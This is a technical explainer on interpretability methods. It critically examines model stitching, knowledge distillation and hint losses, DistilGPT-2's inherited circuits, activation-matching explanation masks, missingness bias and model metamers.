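*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, first posted in 2025, attributes these failures to a gap in ordinary stitching, which tests whether the end part can use the front part's activations but not whether the two networks treat the same inputs as equivalent. For example, a red 7 and a red 4 are equivalent to a network that uses only colour, but not to one that uses only shape.

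The invariance-aware version builds this into the training of T:

1. For each training image, start from random noise and adjust its pixels until the front part gives almost the same activations as for the real image.
2. Train T on these synthetic images, using the outputs or activations that the second network produces on its own for the same synthetic images as the target.
3. Test the stitched network on ordinary images, and measure how closely its probabilities agree with the second network's.

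Suppose the front part uses only colour and the second network only shape. The synthetic version of a red 7 may be a red blur, which the front part can't distinguish from the original but the second network doesn't recognise as a 7. T therefore learns to turn "red" into the second network's response to a blur, and the stitched network does badly on real digits. If both networks ignore the same things, the second network responds to the synthetic image much as it would to the real one, and T learns a useful map. Training T on the correct labels would not test this, because it would not use the second network's responses to the synthetic images.

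The researchers tested this with a normal CIFAR-10 classifier and one that had learned to rely on a coloured pixel that identified the class. They measured high similarity in the deep layers with ordinary stitching, whichever target they used for T. With the invariance-aware version, similarity soon fell to chance. This version also made T much less likely to exploit a class-identifying pixel that neither network had seen in training.

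They also compared the method with CKA, computed on both ordinary and synthetic images. As with stitching, the synthetic images revealed differences between networks that CKA on ordinary images had missed. But CKA on synthetic images sometimes differed considerably from the invariance-aware stitching result, so it can't replace the stitching test.

The synthetic images are also the method's main weakness. They start from noise and may look nothing like a photograph, so a simplified model might score poorly because it disagrees with the original on inputs that neither will receive in use, even if both handle real images the same way. Networks trained to resist small adversarial changes to their inputs scored higher with one another than ordinary networks did, which fits earlier findings that ordinary networks each ignore different things. As with CKA, a retrained copy of the original can provide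 a reference score. The experiments so far cover only image classifiers, and the researchers acknowledge that there is no independent measure of functional similarity to check their results against.

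## Training a small model to match a large one's activations

The comparisons so far mostly involve networks that are already trained. A developer can also train a small model (the student) to resemble a large one (the teacher) by penalising differences between their activations. A low penalty falls far short of guaranteeing that the student reaches its answers through the same intermediate results as the teacher. Most developers use the penalty to improve the student's accuracy, not its faithfulness to the teacher.

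### Distillation and temperature

*Distillation* trains a student on its teacher's outputs, usually alongside the correct labels. The outputs contain information that the labels lack. If the teacher gives a photograph of a cat a small probability of "dog" and almost none of "lorry", the student can learn that cats look more like dogs than like lorries.

A confident teacher's probabilities are so close to 0 and 1 that these differences hardly affect training. Developers therefore divide all the logits by a *temperature* τ above 1 before applying softmax. Logits of 6 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "lorry" give probabilities of 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002. With τ = 3, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, write the loss as

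loss = H(y, q) + λ H(p_τ, q_τ)

Here y is the correct label, q the student's probabilities and p the teacher's, and the subscript τ means the logits were divided by the temperature. H(p, q) is the cross-entropy −Σ_i p_i ln q_i, which equals the KL divergence plus an amount that doesn't depend on the student. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

The temperature also determines how much disagreements about unlikely labels count. KL divergence mostly ignores them, but *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) points out that at very high temperatures the training signal for each label approaches the difference between the two models' logits, however unlikely the label is. Distillation then minimizes something close to the logit distance that can guarantee similar last layers, but the loss still doesn't compare earlier layers.

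### The hint loss

Romero and colleagues wanted students that were narrower than their teachers but had more layers, and distillation alone became less effective as they added layers. They therefore gave the student a *hint*, which is the output of one of the teacher's hidden layers. A chosen layer of the student, the guided layer, has to predict it. Because the guided layer usually has fewer neurons, a small extra network called a *regressor* turns its activations into the prediction:

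hint loss = ½ ‖h_T(x) − r(h_S(x))‖²

The teacher's activations are h_T, the student's are h_S, and r is the regressor. Training has two stages:

1. Train the regressor and the student's layers up to the guided layer to minimise the hint loss.
2. Drop the regressor and train the whole student with the distillation loss.

On CIFAR-10, a student with about 2.5 million parameters reached 91.61% accuracy, while its teacher, with about 9 million, reached 90.18%. The compression succeeded, but the student doesn't compute the same function as the teacher, since a perfect copy would have made the same mistakes.

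The method also did not require the student to follow the teacher's steps. The student's 11th layer learned to predict the teacher's 2nd, so the student could use eleven layers to produce what the teacher produced in two. Stage 2 no longer trains the guided layer to match the teacher's activations, so a claim about the finished student needs a new measurement, with a regressor fitted to the guided layer's activations after that stage.

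### What the regressor permits

Suppose a teacher model takes two numbers, a and b, and outputs "yes" if their sum is positive. Its hint layer has one neuron, whose activation is a + b. Two quite different students can reach a hint loss of zero.

Student A's guided layer copies a and b, and the regressor adds them. The regressor is not part of the finished student, so the student itself hasn't added anything yet.

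Student B's guided layer contains both a + b and a. The regressor reads the sum, but the student's later layers don't use it and answer "yes" whenever a is positive. If a is always larger in absolute value than b in the training data, student B gets every training example right. For a = 5 and b = −2, it answers "yes", as the teacher does. For a = 2 and b = −5, the teacher answers "no" because the sum is −3, but student B answers "yes", even though the hint loss is still zero.

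A low hint loss therefore means that the teacher's activations can be recovered from the student's. It doesn't show that the student uses them, and the loss doesn't penalise the student for carrying other information and using that instead.

A more powerful regressor can do more of the computation itself. If the teacher's neuron contained a × b, a nonlinear regressor could recover it from a and b, but a linear one could not. A regressor as powerful as the teacher's early layers could compute the hint from an unchanged copy of the input, and we could then learn nothing about the student from the loss. Geiger and colleagues raised the same problem about unrestricted mappings between networks and algorithms.

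The regressor in *FitNets* applies the same nonlinear function as the hint layer, so it can compute roughly as much as one layer can. For images, Romero and colleagues also restricted it to a small neighbourhood around each position. Suppose the guided layer has 64 numbers at each of 10 × 10 positions and the hint layer has 128 at each of 8 × 8. A regressor that reads every position needs about 52 million weights, while one that reads 3 × 3 neighbourhoods needs 73,728. They did this to save memory, but the restriction also makes a low loss more informative, because the regressor can't gather information from across the image.

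### Choosing a distance

If both layers have the same width, developers can omit the regressor and compare the activations neuron by neuron. This test is much stricter, but the result still depends on which distance measure they use. Squared error depends on the size of the activations, while cosine distance depends only on their direction. Neither gives much weight to a small activation that determines the output.

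In the earlier example, activations of (10, 0.1) meant "yes" and (10, −0.1) meant "no". A student that reverses the sign of the second number, and otherwise works like the teacher, gets every answer wrong. Yet its cosine distance from the teacher is 0.0002, and its squared error is 0.04, while the squared length of the activations is about 100.

Some developers match other quantities, such as attention scores or the relations between inputs. Comparing these relations, as RSA does, requires no regressor but has the weaknesses of similarity scores.

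### Why the choice of layers matters little

A student with fewer layers than its teacher can't match every teacher layer, so developers have proposed many rules for choosing which layers to pair. Yu, Wen and Mou (2025) compared four of these rules in *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation*. They distilled 12-layer teachers into students with three layers, or with three layers in each part if the model had separate parts for reading and writing text. Forward matching pairs the student's early layers with the teacher's early layers, while reverse matching pairs them with the teacher's late layers. The other two rules pair layers at random or match every student layer to the teacher's middle layer.

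The table gives accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and English-Romanian translation quality in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text. Some students started from random weights and others from copies of some of the teacher's layers.

| Matching | MNLI, random start | MNLI, copied layers | Translation, random start | Translation, copied layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
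| None | 63.2% | 77.4% | 8.02 | 22.36 |
| Forward | 72.5% | 79.7% | 18.13 | 22.65 |
| Reverse | 69.3% | 79.2% | 17.15 | 21.57 |
| All to the middle | 74.0% | 79.4% | 17.16 | 21.89 |
| Random | 71.2% | 79.3% | 16.70 | 22.04 |

Matching the teacher's activations clearly helped students that started from random weights, and even matching layers in reverse order gave most of the benefit. Students that started with copied layers gained about two points on MNLI, and in translation only forward matching beat no matching. When the task was turning data into text, every kind of matching made students that started from random weights worse, which Yu and colleagues suspect was due to overfitting.

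Yu and colleagues' explanation is that, seen from the student's activations, the teacher's layers lie in roughly the same direction. For example, if the student is at (0, 0) and two teacher layers are at (10, 3) and (10, −3), training the student to match either one moves it mostly to the right. The researchers measured the angles between these directions in two of the tasks and found that most were acute.

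Hints probably help by moving the student's activations into a generally useful region and making training easier. If they worked by teaching the student the teacher's sequence of steps, reversing the sequence should have removed most of the benefit. The first explanation also fits Romero and colleagues' description of hints as a form of regularisation, a constraint that helps a network generalise. But Yu and colleagues measured performance, so forward matching could still produce students whose steps are closer to the teacher's.

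A student's activations can also become similar to its teacher's without hints. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) found that image classifiers trained only on a teacher's outputs had higher CKA with the teacher than those trained on labels, especially when the students had little data. Researchers therefore need to compare a student trained with a hint loss to one distilled without it before crediting the hint loss for the similarity.

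### Accurate students that disagree with their teachers

Stanton and colleagues use *fidelity* to mean output agreement, or how closely a student's predictions match its teacher's. They measure it by top-1 agreement and average KL divergence. They distinguish it from accuracy on new data, which most research on distillation had tried to improve.

For an easy first case, they trained a small digit classifier on 200 images, to about 85% accuracy. They then distilled it into a network with the same architecture, using a much larger collection of characters. With enough examples, the student agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test images, including most of those the teacher got wrong.

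When Stanton and colleagues repeated this with a 56-layer classifier and photographs in 100 classes, agreement stayed far below 99%, although the student again had the same architecture as its teacher and could in principle have matched it perfectly. Adding computer-generated images to the training data increased agreement but reduced the student's accuracy, because the student had been more accurate than its teacher. With a teacher made of three networks, agreement and accuracy rose together, but agreement was still far from perfect. They concluded that a key cause was that the training problem is hard to solve, since students disagreed with their teachers even on the data used for distillation.

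High agreement can also be misleading, because accurate models agree often even when neither learned from the other. A model with 75% accuracy must agree with a 95% accurate model on at least 70% of inputs, while a model with 55% accuracy can agree with the 95% accurate model on at most 60%. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained a second student in the same way from an independent teacher. If both students agree equally often with the original teacher, the agreement comes from general accuracy. Researchers could use the same control for students trained with a hint loss.

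The 2025 studies suggest that distillation transfers specific information from the teacher, though not a complete copy of it. Lanzillotta and colleagues trained students on a tenth of the data for a 100-class photograph task, and training on labels gave 35.4% accuracy. Spreading some of each label's probability evenly across the wrong classes added only 0.4 points, while using the teacher's probabilities added 25.5. The student evidently benefits from the information about the classes in the teacher's outputs, not just from softer targets.

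*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) studied language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 19 tasks. Distillation improved average performance by up to 10% for the smaller models, but by only about 1.3% for the largest. On mathematics, there was no statistically significant relation between a student's accuracy and its agreement with the teacher. Accurate students also did not always reproduce the teacher's written reasoning.

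The finding about reasoning is weaker than it sounds, because Ramesh and colleagues measured similarity with BLEU, which scores overlap in wording. "23 × 4 = 92 and 23 × 10 = 230" describes the same method as "ten lots of 23, then four more", but the two share few words. Written reasoning may also differ from the computation inside the model. The results on agreement don't have these problems, and they are enough to show that a student's accuracy can't be used as a measure of its fidelity.

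### GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2

Two language models can have similar activations and still behave very differently, as a comparison of DistilGPT-2 and the smallest GPT-2 shows. DistilGPT-2 is a six-layer student of the smallest GPT-2, which has twelve layers of the same width. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) ran both models on 1,000 short texts from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. They averaged each layer's activations over all the tokens in each text, then computed a bias-corrected form of CKA.

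When they paired student and teacher layers at about the same relative depth, the mean CKA was 0.921. It was 0.9998 for the early layers, 0.967 for the middle ones and 0.790 for the late ones. Pairing layers by layer number lowered the mean to 0.752 and the late-layer score to 0.314. They concluded that the student had compressed the teacher's sequence of activations into fewer layers instead of stopping halfway through it.

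They also gave both models the indirect-object task and the task of completing a range of years with a later year. The last row shows perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss, so lower is better.

| | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the indirect object to the other name | 94.8% | 35.2% |
| Logit difference between the two names | 2.94 | −0.47 |
| Accuracy at giving a later year | 94.0% | 87.3% |
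| Total probability of later years | 0.855 | 0.750 |
| Perplexity on TinyStories | 11.54 | 17.55 |

Guessing between the two names would give 50%, so the student is systematically wrong. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that the student may favour whichever name occurs more often, but they did not test this. On the year task, the student scores 0.750 and the teacher 0.855, so the student keeps 87.7% of the teacher's performance. In GPT-2, head 1 of layer 9 (head 9.1, counting from zero) helps to compare the years. The student's head 4.1 has very similar attention patterns, with a mean correlation of 0.945, and is among the components that contribute most to the answer. The researchers conclude that training moved the mechanism into an earlier layer.

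The CKA scores are compatible with the failure on names because they were measured on different text. In the indirect-object task, the model chooses between the names at the last token, so averaging over a whole story hides what matters. The average over layers also hides the lower score for the late layers, where GPT-2's main name-copying heads are. A fairer test would compare activations at the last token of the task prompts.

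Faumi and Sumanathilaka regard perplexity as another summary measure that does not reveal the failure. A 52% increase in perplexity does not show which ability the student has lost, but it is a clear sign that the two models differ. The researchers acknowledge that all of these results come from one pair of models and two tasks.

### What DistilGPT-2's training matched

Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe the student's training as language modelling combined with distillation from the teacher's outputs, but the model's documentation shows that the training included more than this. With only those two components, the result would be weak evidence about matching activations.

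Hugging Face made DistilGPT-2, and its model card, *DistilGPT2*, states only that the training procedure was similar to the one for DistilBERT, a student of BERT. In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) combined a language modelling loss, a distillation loss and a cosine distance loss. A forum thread, *Distilgpt2 pre-training configuration*, gives the weights for DistilGPT-2 as 5 for the distillation loss, 2 for language modelling and 1 for the cosine loss.

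In a revision of the training code, Hugging Face's *[distillation] big update w/ new weights* (2019), the cosine loss measures the angle between the two models' last-hidden-layer activations at every token, without a regressor. Hugging Face's later training script also applies to GPT-2.

DistilGPT-2's training matched hidden activations at only one layer, and only in direction. The student still lost the indirect-object behaviour. A loss averaged over ordinary text can easily stay low despite such a failure. If one token in 1,000 depended on the mechanism, and the cosine loss at that token were as high as 0.5, the average would rise by only 0.0005.

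The settings also suggest a simpler explanation for the surviving head. The student's starting weights are in a file called "gpt2_0247911". In the DistilBERT code, a script identified by the same digits copies the teacher's layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11 into the student's six layers. If the developers did the same with GPT-2, the student's layer 4 began as an exact copy of the teacher's layer 9, and head 4.1 as a copy of head 9.1. Training would then have preserved the head rather than rebuilt it elsewhere.

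Copying would also complicate the researchers' explanation for the failure, which is that a circuit survives if its steps fit into the student's depth. They count 19 of the 24 indirect-object heads as missing because these are in the teacher's layers 6 to 11. But the student would have started with copies of those in layers 7, 9 and 11, including three of the five main name-copying heads. The circuit may have failed because the copying left out layers 8 and 10, which also contain some of its heads, and training never made up for their absence. Distilling new six-layer students from other sets of layers, and from random weights, would help distinguish these explanations.

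### Distilled Circuits

A study of another task supports the idea that the student inherited its heads. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, gave the same two models sequences such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2", which continued until the next token should be the next number. They ablated components to find each model's circuit, then compared attention patterns to match heads between the two. The last two columns give the fall in logit difference after ablating each head.

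| Role | Teacher's head | Student's head | Fall in teacher | Fall in student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects numbers | 4.4 | 2.4 | 33% | 88% |
| Moves them to the last token | 7.11 | 3.11 | 42% | 73% |
| Helps find the next number | 9.1 | 4.1 | 35% | 78% |
| Detects similar items | 1.5 | None found | 28% | – |

All three matches are exactly where copying would have put them. The student has 72 heads, so three random matches would all fit this pattern about once in 373,000 tries. Copying would also have left out both the layer 1 head with no counterpart and a layer 8 MLP that Haskins and Adams could not find in the student. They suggest that training discarded these components because they were unimportant or unhelpful, but the student may never have had them.

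Some of the evidence points to changes during training. The MLP in the student's layer 4 resembles the teacher's MLPs in layers 9 and 10 (similarity scores of 0.63 and 0.69), so it may have learned to do part of what a layer the developers didn't copy does. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that the student's head 1.5 strongly affects the year task, much like the teacher's head 1.5. Inheritance explains this less well, because the student's layer 1 would have started as the teacher's layer 2.

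The table also shows that the student relies more on each head than the teacher does. Haskins and Adams attribute this to a lack of backup heads, and found a similar pattern in two other pairs of models. On average, ablating a component hurt DistilGPT-2 about four times as much as GPT-2. Part of this difference arises because DistilGPT-2 has half as many components, which would double the average even if the total effect were the same. But the difference still matters to anyone who wants to edit or prune the student.

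Haskins and Adams also propose a score for comparing such mechanisms automatically. For each component of the teacher, they find the student's component with the most similar activations and calculate

similarity × (1 − |influence in teacher − influence in student|)

Influence is the effect of ablating a component, divided by the largest such effect in the same model. The score is the average over all the teacher's components. Adding noise to the student's activations lowered the score, which is a useful basic check.

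However, the score for the indirect-object task was 0.918, even though the paper's figures imply that the student's average logit difference was about −0.54, meaning it favored the wrong name on average. The score may be high because unimportant components dominate the average. GPT-2 has 156 heads and MLPs. If 150 of them had no influence and a similarity of 0.95 to components in the student that also had no influence, the score would be 0.91 even if the six important ones added nothing to it. Dividing by the largest effect also hides whether a model can do the task. GPT-2 and DistilBERT scored 0.765 on number sequences although they are not teacher and student, so 0.765 is a better reference point than zero.

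### What a low hint loss supports

A low hint loss shows only that, on the inputs tested, the regressor can recover the teacher's activations at the chosen layer from the student's with little error. The result supports a stronger claim if the inputs weren't used in training, the regressor is linear, and the same kind of regressor does much worse on an untrained student. Even then, it doesn't establish that the student produced its activations by the same steps as the teacher or that its later layers use them.

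Patching can test whether the two networks compute their answers the same way. On the input a = 5, b = −2, the teacher's hint layer contains the sum, 3, while student B's guided layer contains both the sum and a copy of a. Replacing the sum with −3 in both networks changes the teacher's answer to "no", but student B still answers "yes". This mismatch appears even if the two networks give the same answer on every input in the dataset.

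We can also do the opposite and change student B's copy of a from 5 to −5, which does not affect the regressor's prediction. A student that relies only on the teacher's variable should give the same answer as before, but student B's answer changes to "no", which shows that it uses the shortcut.

Student A passes both tests if its later layers add a and b. It then uses the sum as the teacher does, but computes it later. Whether that counts as the same mechanism depends on how detailed the claim is. Patching at several layers would show where each network does the addition. Developers can also train for some of this similarity by matching how the two networks respond to small changes in their inputs, as some do with transcoders.

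For DistilGPT-2, the equivalent test would follow the year task from the heads that read the first year, through head 4.1, to the output. Researchers would patch each step with activations from a prompt with a different year, do the same at the matching step in GPT-2, and compare how the probabilities of all possible years change. Faumi and Sumanathilaka recommend testing this whole chain because so far they have matched one head's attention patterns and patched only the early heads. Matching attention patterns are weak evidence by themselves. In the same study, one of the student's heads had a correlation of 0.78 with a name-copying head in GPT-2 but did not attend selectively to the right name.

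## Testing a simplified input by the activations it produces

Researchers can also keep the model fixed and shrink its input. They look for a small part of a photograph that gives the original model nearly the same activations as the whole, and present it as the reason for the model's answer. The penalty has the same form as a hint loss, but the comparison is simpler because both inputs pass through one network. Each neuron can be compared with itself, without a regressor. If the activations match exactly at a layer that no connection bypasses, they also match at every later layer. In practice the match is only approximate, so a search for the smallest input can find one that stays within the allowed error but that the model processes differently.

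### The terms of activation matching

Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, train a small network from scratch for each image x. It produces a mask m, with a 1 for every pixel to keep and a 0 for every pixel to drop. The explanation is the pixel-by-pixel product:

e = m ⊙ x

The main term in the loss is a weighted sum of distances between layers:

L_act = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ d(φ_ℓ(x), φ_ℓ(e))

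Here φ_ℓ(x) stands for the activations of layer ℓ after ReLU, α_ℓ is the layer's weight, and d is either squared error or cosine distance. The loss has six other terms, each with its own weight. In experiments on ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, Suhail and colleagues compared activations at five layers by mean squared error. In the table, p_x and p_e are the model's probabilities for the image and the explanation, and y is the top label for the whole image.

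| Term | Formula | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −ln p_e(y) | A higher probability for y |
| KL divergence | KL(p_x ‖ p_e) | The same probabilities for all labels |
| Area | Σ m_i | Fewer pixels |
| Binarisation | Σ (m_i − m_i²) | Mask values of exactly 0 or 1 |
| Roughness (total variation) | Sum of the differences between neighbouring mask values | Compact regions |
| Random background | −ln p_ẽ(y) | A high probability for y when noise fills the dropped area |

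The area term can't distinguish a patch from scattered dots, which is why the loss also penalises roughness. A 10 × 10 square and 100 isolated pixels both have an area of 100, but their roughness is 40 and 400. For the random background, Suhail and colleagues build a second image from the kept pixels and random values r:

ẽ = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ r

If the kept pixels contain all the evidence for the label, the noise should not change it.

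### Whether the explanation follows the same computation

Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) extend the method to other classifiers in *EXP-CAM*. They claim that the activation term makes the explanation follow "the same internal computation trajectory as the original input". Their results give several reasons to doubt this.

When Suhail and colleagues trained the mask with only the terms for matching activations and outputs, it kept nearly the whole image. This is expected, because L_act and the KL divergence are both zero when the mask keeps everything, and no smaller mask can do better. The area penalty shrinks the mask, so the final mask is a compromise between the terms and is "minimal" only for the chosen weights. They chose these weights separately for each image. The activation and area weights were 1 and 15 for a house finch, and 1.5 and 80 for a window shade. These numbers don't show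 which term dominates, because the terms have different scales.

The outputs also change. For a photograph of an EntleBucher, a breed of dog, the mask kept about 5% of the pixels, and the probability of the label rose from 0.26 to 0.53. Treating all the other labels as one gives a lower limit on the KL divergence, which here is 0.26 ln(0.26/0.53) + 0.74 ln(0.74/0.47), or about 0.15. The table shows this and four more of their examples:

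| Label and classifier | Probability, whole image | Probability, explanation | KL divergence, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntleBucher, ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Granny Smith apple, ConvNeXt | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Window shade, EfficientNet | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Jackfruit, MobileNet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Basketball, vision transformer | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.0005 |

Suhail and colleagues attribute the increase for the dog to the removal of irrelevant background. That may be right, but the background was then affecting the original model's output, and an explanation without it leaves out part of the computation. The loss also encourages such increases. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the label's probability approaches 1, while KL divergence is lowest at the original probability p. With weights λ_CE and λ_KL, the two terms together are lowest at

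q = (λ_CE + λ_KL p) / (λ_CE + λ_KL)

For the window shade, the weights were 25 and 7.5, so q is (25 + 7.5 × 0.22)/32.5 = 0.82, close to the 0.78 that the explanation received. Training with these weights rewards an answer much more confident than the one being explained.

A close match in the earliest layers is also impossible for most photographs, so any close match must come from deeper layers. A neuron in ResNet-18's first layer receives a 7 × 7 square of pixels. If the mask removes the whole square, the neuron receives only zeros and gives the same activation whether the photograph showed grass, carpet or a person's leg. A compact mask that keeps 5% of the image removes the whole square at most positions.

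Adding up the distances can hide a layer where the match fails. Suppose the average squared activation is 1 in four layers and 0.01 in a fifth, and all five have equal weight. One mask gives an error of 5% of that average in every layer, for a total of 0.2005. Another gives 4% in the first four layers but sets every activation in the fifth to zero, for a total of 4 × 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.17. The second mask scores better because its total is lower. Dividing each distance by the size of the layer's activations would fix this, but a sum could still hide one bad layer among several good ones. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* gives no distances for individual layers, so readers can't check how closely any of them matched.

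In *Med-CAM*, the medical version, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2026) use the same loss terms. They weight activation matching, minimality and robustness 10:100:10 for breast tissue slides and 10:150:20 for skin lesions. After masking, average confidence rose from 85% to 96% on the slides and from 75% to 93% on the lesions. They present this as an improvement, but an image that raises a model's confidence to 93% does little to explain to a doctor why the model was 75% confident in the original.

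A diagnosis of "healthy" is even harder to explain with a small region. For a normal brain scan, the mask kept the outer boundary of the brain and some central tissue. Those pixels can't show that the brain has no tumour, because one could be in the part that the mask dropped.

### Masked images are unlike the training data

A classifier trained on ordinary photographs has rarely seen one with large blank areas. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 16 × 16 patches of photographs and found that a ResNet-50 often responded to the pattern of missing patches. It labelled a partly masked flatworm "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing. Its answers changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first. With a quarter of the image gone, they were largely unrelated to what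 the photograph showed.

Activation matching removes far more than a quarter of the pixels without changing the label, because it searches for a mask that does this. Some of the remaining pixels may have been kept because they counteract the effect of the blank area, even though they contributed little to the answer for the whole photograph.

The fill colour matters as well. LIME, a popular explanation method, scores regions of an image by covering many different combinations of them with a fill colour. Jain and colleagues ran it on the ResNet with eight different fill colours, and the explanations agreed with one another barely more than random ones did.

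Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found the same kind of bias in a brain scan classifier. Blacking out irrelevant patches changed its answer from "tumor" to "healthy" while the tumour was still visible. This makes the *Med-CAM* example of a normal scan even less convincing, because if masking pushes a classifier towards "healthy", a masked scan can keep that label without containing any evidence for it. The two studies used different classifiers, so someone would have to measure the bias in the one that *Med-CAM* explains.

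Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias as the KL divergence between how often the model gives each label on masked inputs and on unmasked ones. If a model labels half of the unmasked scans "tumor" but only a tenth of the masked ones, the bias is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.37. The measure misses errors that cancel out, so it would be zero if masking changed equal numbers of labels from "tumor" to "healthy" and from "healthy" to "tumor".

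One way to reduce this bias is to use a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and treats each as a token, so researchers can leave tokens out without filling the gap. Jain and colleagues found that this largely avoided the bias, but the mask can only remove whole patches. Retraining the ResNet on images with half of their patches missing also helped, although the explanation then describes the retrained model rather than the original.

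Sridhar and colleagues instead fit a linear correction to the model's logits, which reduced the bias about as well as more resource-intensive methods, and sometimes better. They conclude that the bias is often superficial. Their correction does little to help with activation matching, though, because it doesn't change the activations inside the model.

### Meaningless pixels that are enough

An image classifier can give a confident answer from a small set of pixels that makes no sense to a person. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) removed pixels from CIFAR-10 images one at a time, always choosing the pixel whose removal reduced the model's confidence least, until 5% were left. They then tested the classifiers on these images without retraining them.

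| Classifier | Whole images | Selected 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

The classifiers were on average slightly more confident about the selected pixels than about the whole images, much like the classifiers in *EXP-CAM*. Four people who tried to label a sample of the selected pixels got 19% right, compared with the 10% expected by chance. People label about 94% of the whole images correctly. Carter and colleagues use the term *overinterpretation* for cases where a model is highly confident in a label but a person sees nothing relevant to it.

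In the larger photographs of ImageNet, the pixels that were enough for 90% confidence often lay outside the object. For a traffic light they included sky, and for a pizza they ran along the edge of the plate and the table.

Such patterns might be quirks of one trained network or real regularities in the dataset. Carter and colleagues argue that they are real regularities, because new networks trained only on the selected pixels reached nearly full accuracy on test images reduced in the same way. However, the selection depends on the first network's answer, so the positions of the pixels can reveal the label, which weakens this evidence. If the selection kept pixels on the left for cats and on the right for dogs, a new network could learn the labels without using the colours. A second ResNet18, trained in the same way from different random weights, correctly labelled only 25.8% of the images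 reduced to the first one's selected pixels, which suggests that the patterns are at least partly specific to one network.

An image may also contain several sets of pixels that are each enough to produce the model's answer. In *EXP-CAM*, a mask for a photograph of several zucchini keeps only one zucchini. The others might have been enough too, and the original model may have used them all.

The roughness penalty makes this harder to notice. Without it, Suhail and colleagues often got scattered specks, which they considered less interpretable than the compact regions they got with it, which tend to look like parts of objects. But if a network relies on scattered specks, a faithful explanation should show them. Carter and colleagues warn that methods biased towards what people expect to see can make a model appear to work as intended when it doesn't.

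Averaging several networks and training with random pixels missing were both partial remedies. Each increased the number of pixels needed for a confident answer, and training with missing pixels also raised accuracy on corrupted images by about six percentage points.

### Different inputs with matching activations

These results concern outputs, but closely matching the activations at one late layer doesn't rule out such cases either, as Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) showed in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. Like invariance-aware stitching, their method turns noise into an input whose activations at a chosen layer nearly match those of a natural image or sound. They call this input a *model metamer*, after colours that look identical to people despite being different mixtures of light.

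They accepted a metamer only if the model gave it the same label as the original. Its activations also had to match the original's far better than those of two random training examples matched each other, by three different measures. People then sorted the images into 16 categories. Metamers from early layers looked much like the original photographs, but those from the last layers often looked like noise, and people sorted them little better than chance. This happened in all ten standard image classifiers they tested, even though the metamers' activations typically had correlations close to 1 with the originals'.

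When two inputs produce matching activations at a late layer, the layers after it also match, but Feather and colleagues point out that the earlier ones generally differ. Someone who sees a dog's face in a masked photograph and concludes that the model recognised the dog by its face is also making a claim about the earlier layers, which a late match doesn't establish.

A mask can only hide pixels, so it allows less freedom than the method of Feather and colleagues, which could change every pixel to any value. But an image of 224 × 224 pixels still has 2 to the power of 50,176 possible masks, and the CIFAR-10 results show that even much smaller images leave enough freedom to find meaningless subsets of pixels. Matching several layers, including early ones, is a better safeguard than relying on the limits of masks, because it rules out inputs that resemble the original only late in the network.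 However, it conflicts with the goal of keeping very few pixels.

Later work has confirmed the problem in other networks. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) adjusts random images so that their final activations in a vision transformer match those of a chosen photograph. In *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025) altered retinal photographs too slightly for people to notice, but enough to move their activations towards those of an image with a different diagnosis. On one dataset, the altered images' activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 with those of the target and 0.34 with those of their own originals. The classifier's accuracy fell from 81% to about 5%. In such a model, similar activations are poor evidence that two images show the same medical condition.

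Feather and colleagues found that training a model to resist small adversarial changes made its metamers easier for people to recognise, though still much harder to recognise than natural images. Other models often failed to recognise them too, so part of the problem is specific to each network.

In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) generated images that matched the activations of several networks at once. Matching four convolutional networks gave recognisable images even for late layers, but matching a group of standard transformers did not. Combining networks could also make masks look more sensible, but it would remove the peculiarities of the one model that the mask is meant to explain.

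### Proofs and sampled backgrounds

The random-background term tests whether the kept pixels are enough by trying some replacements for the rest. A *formal sufficient reason* has to withstand every replacement in a stated range. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, define it for a set S of features, such as pixels, as

for all z within ε of x: top label of (x_S, z_rest) = top label of x

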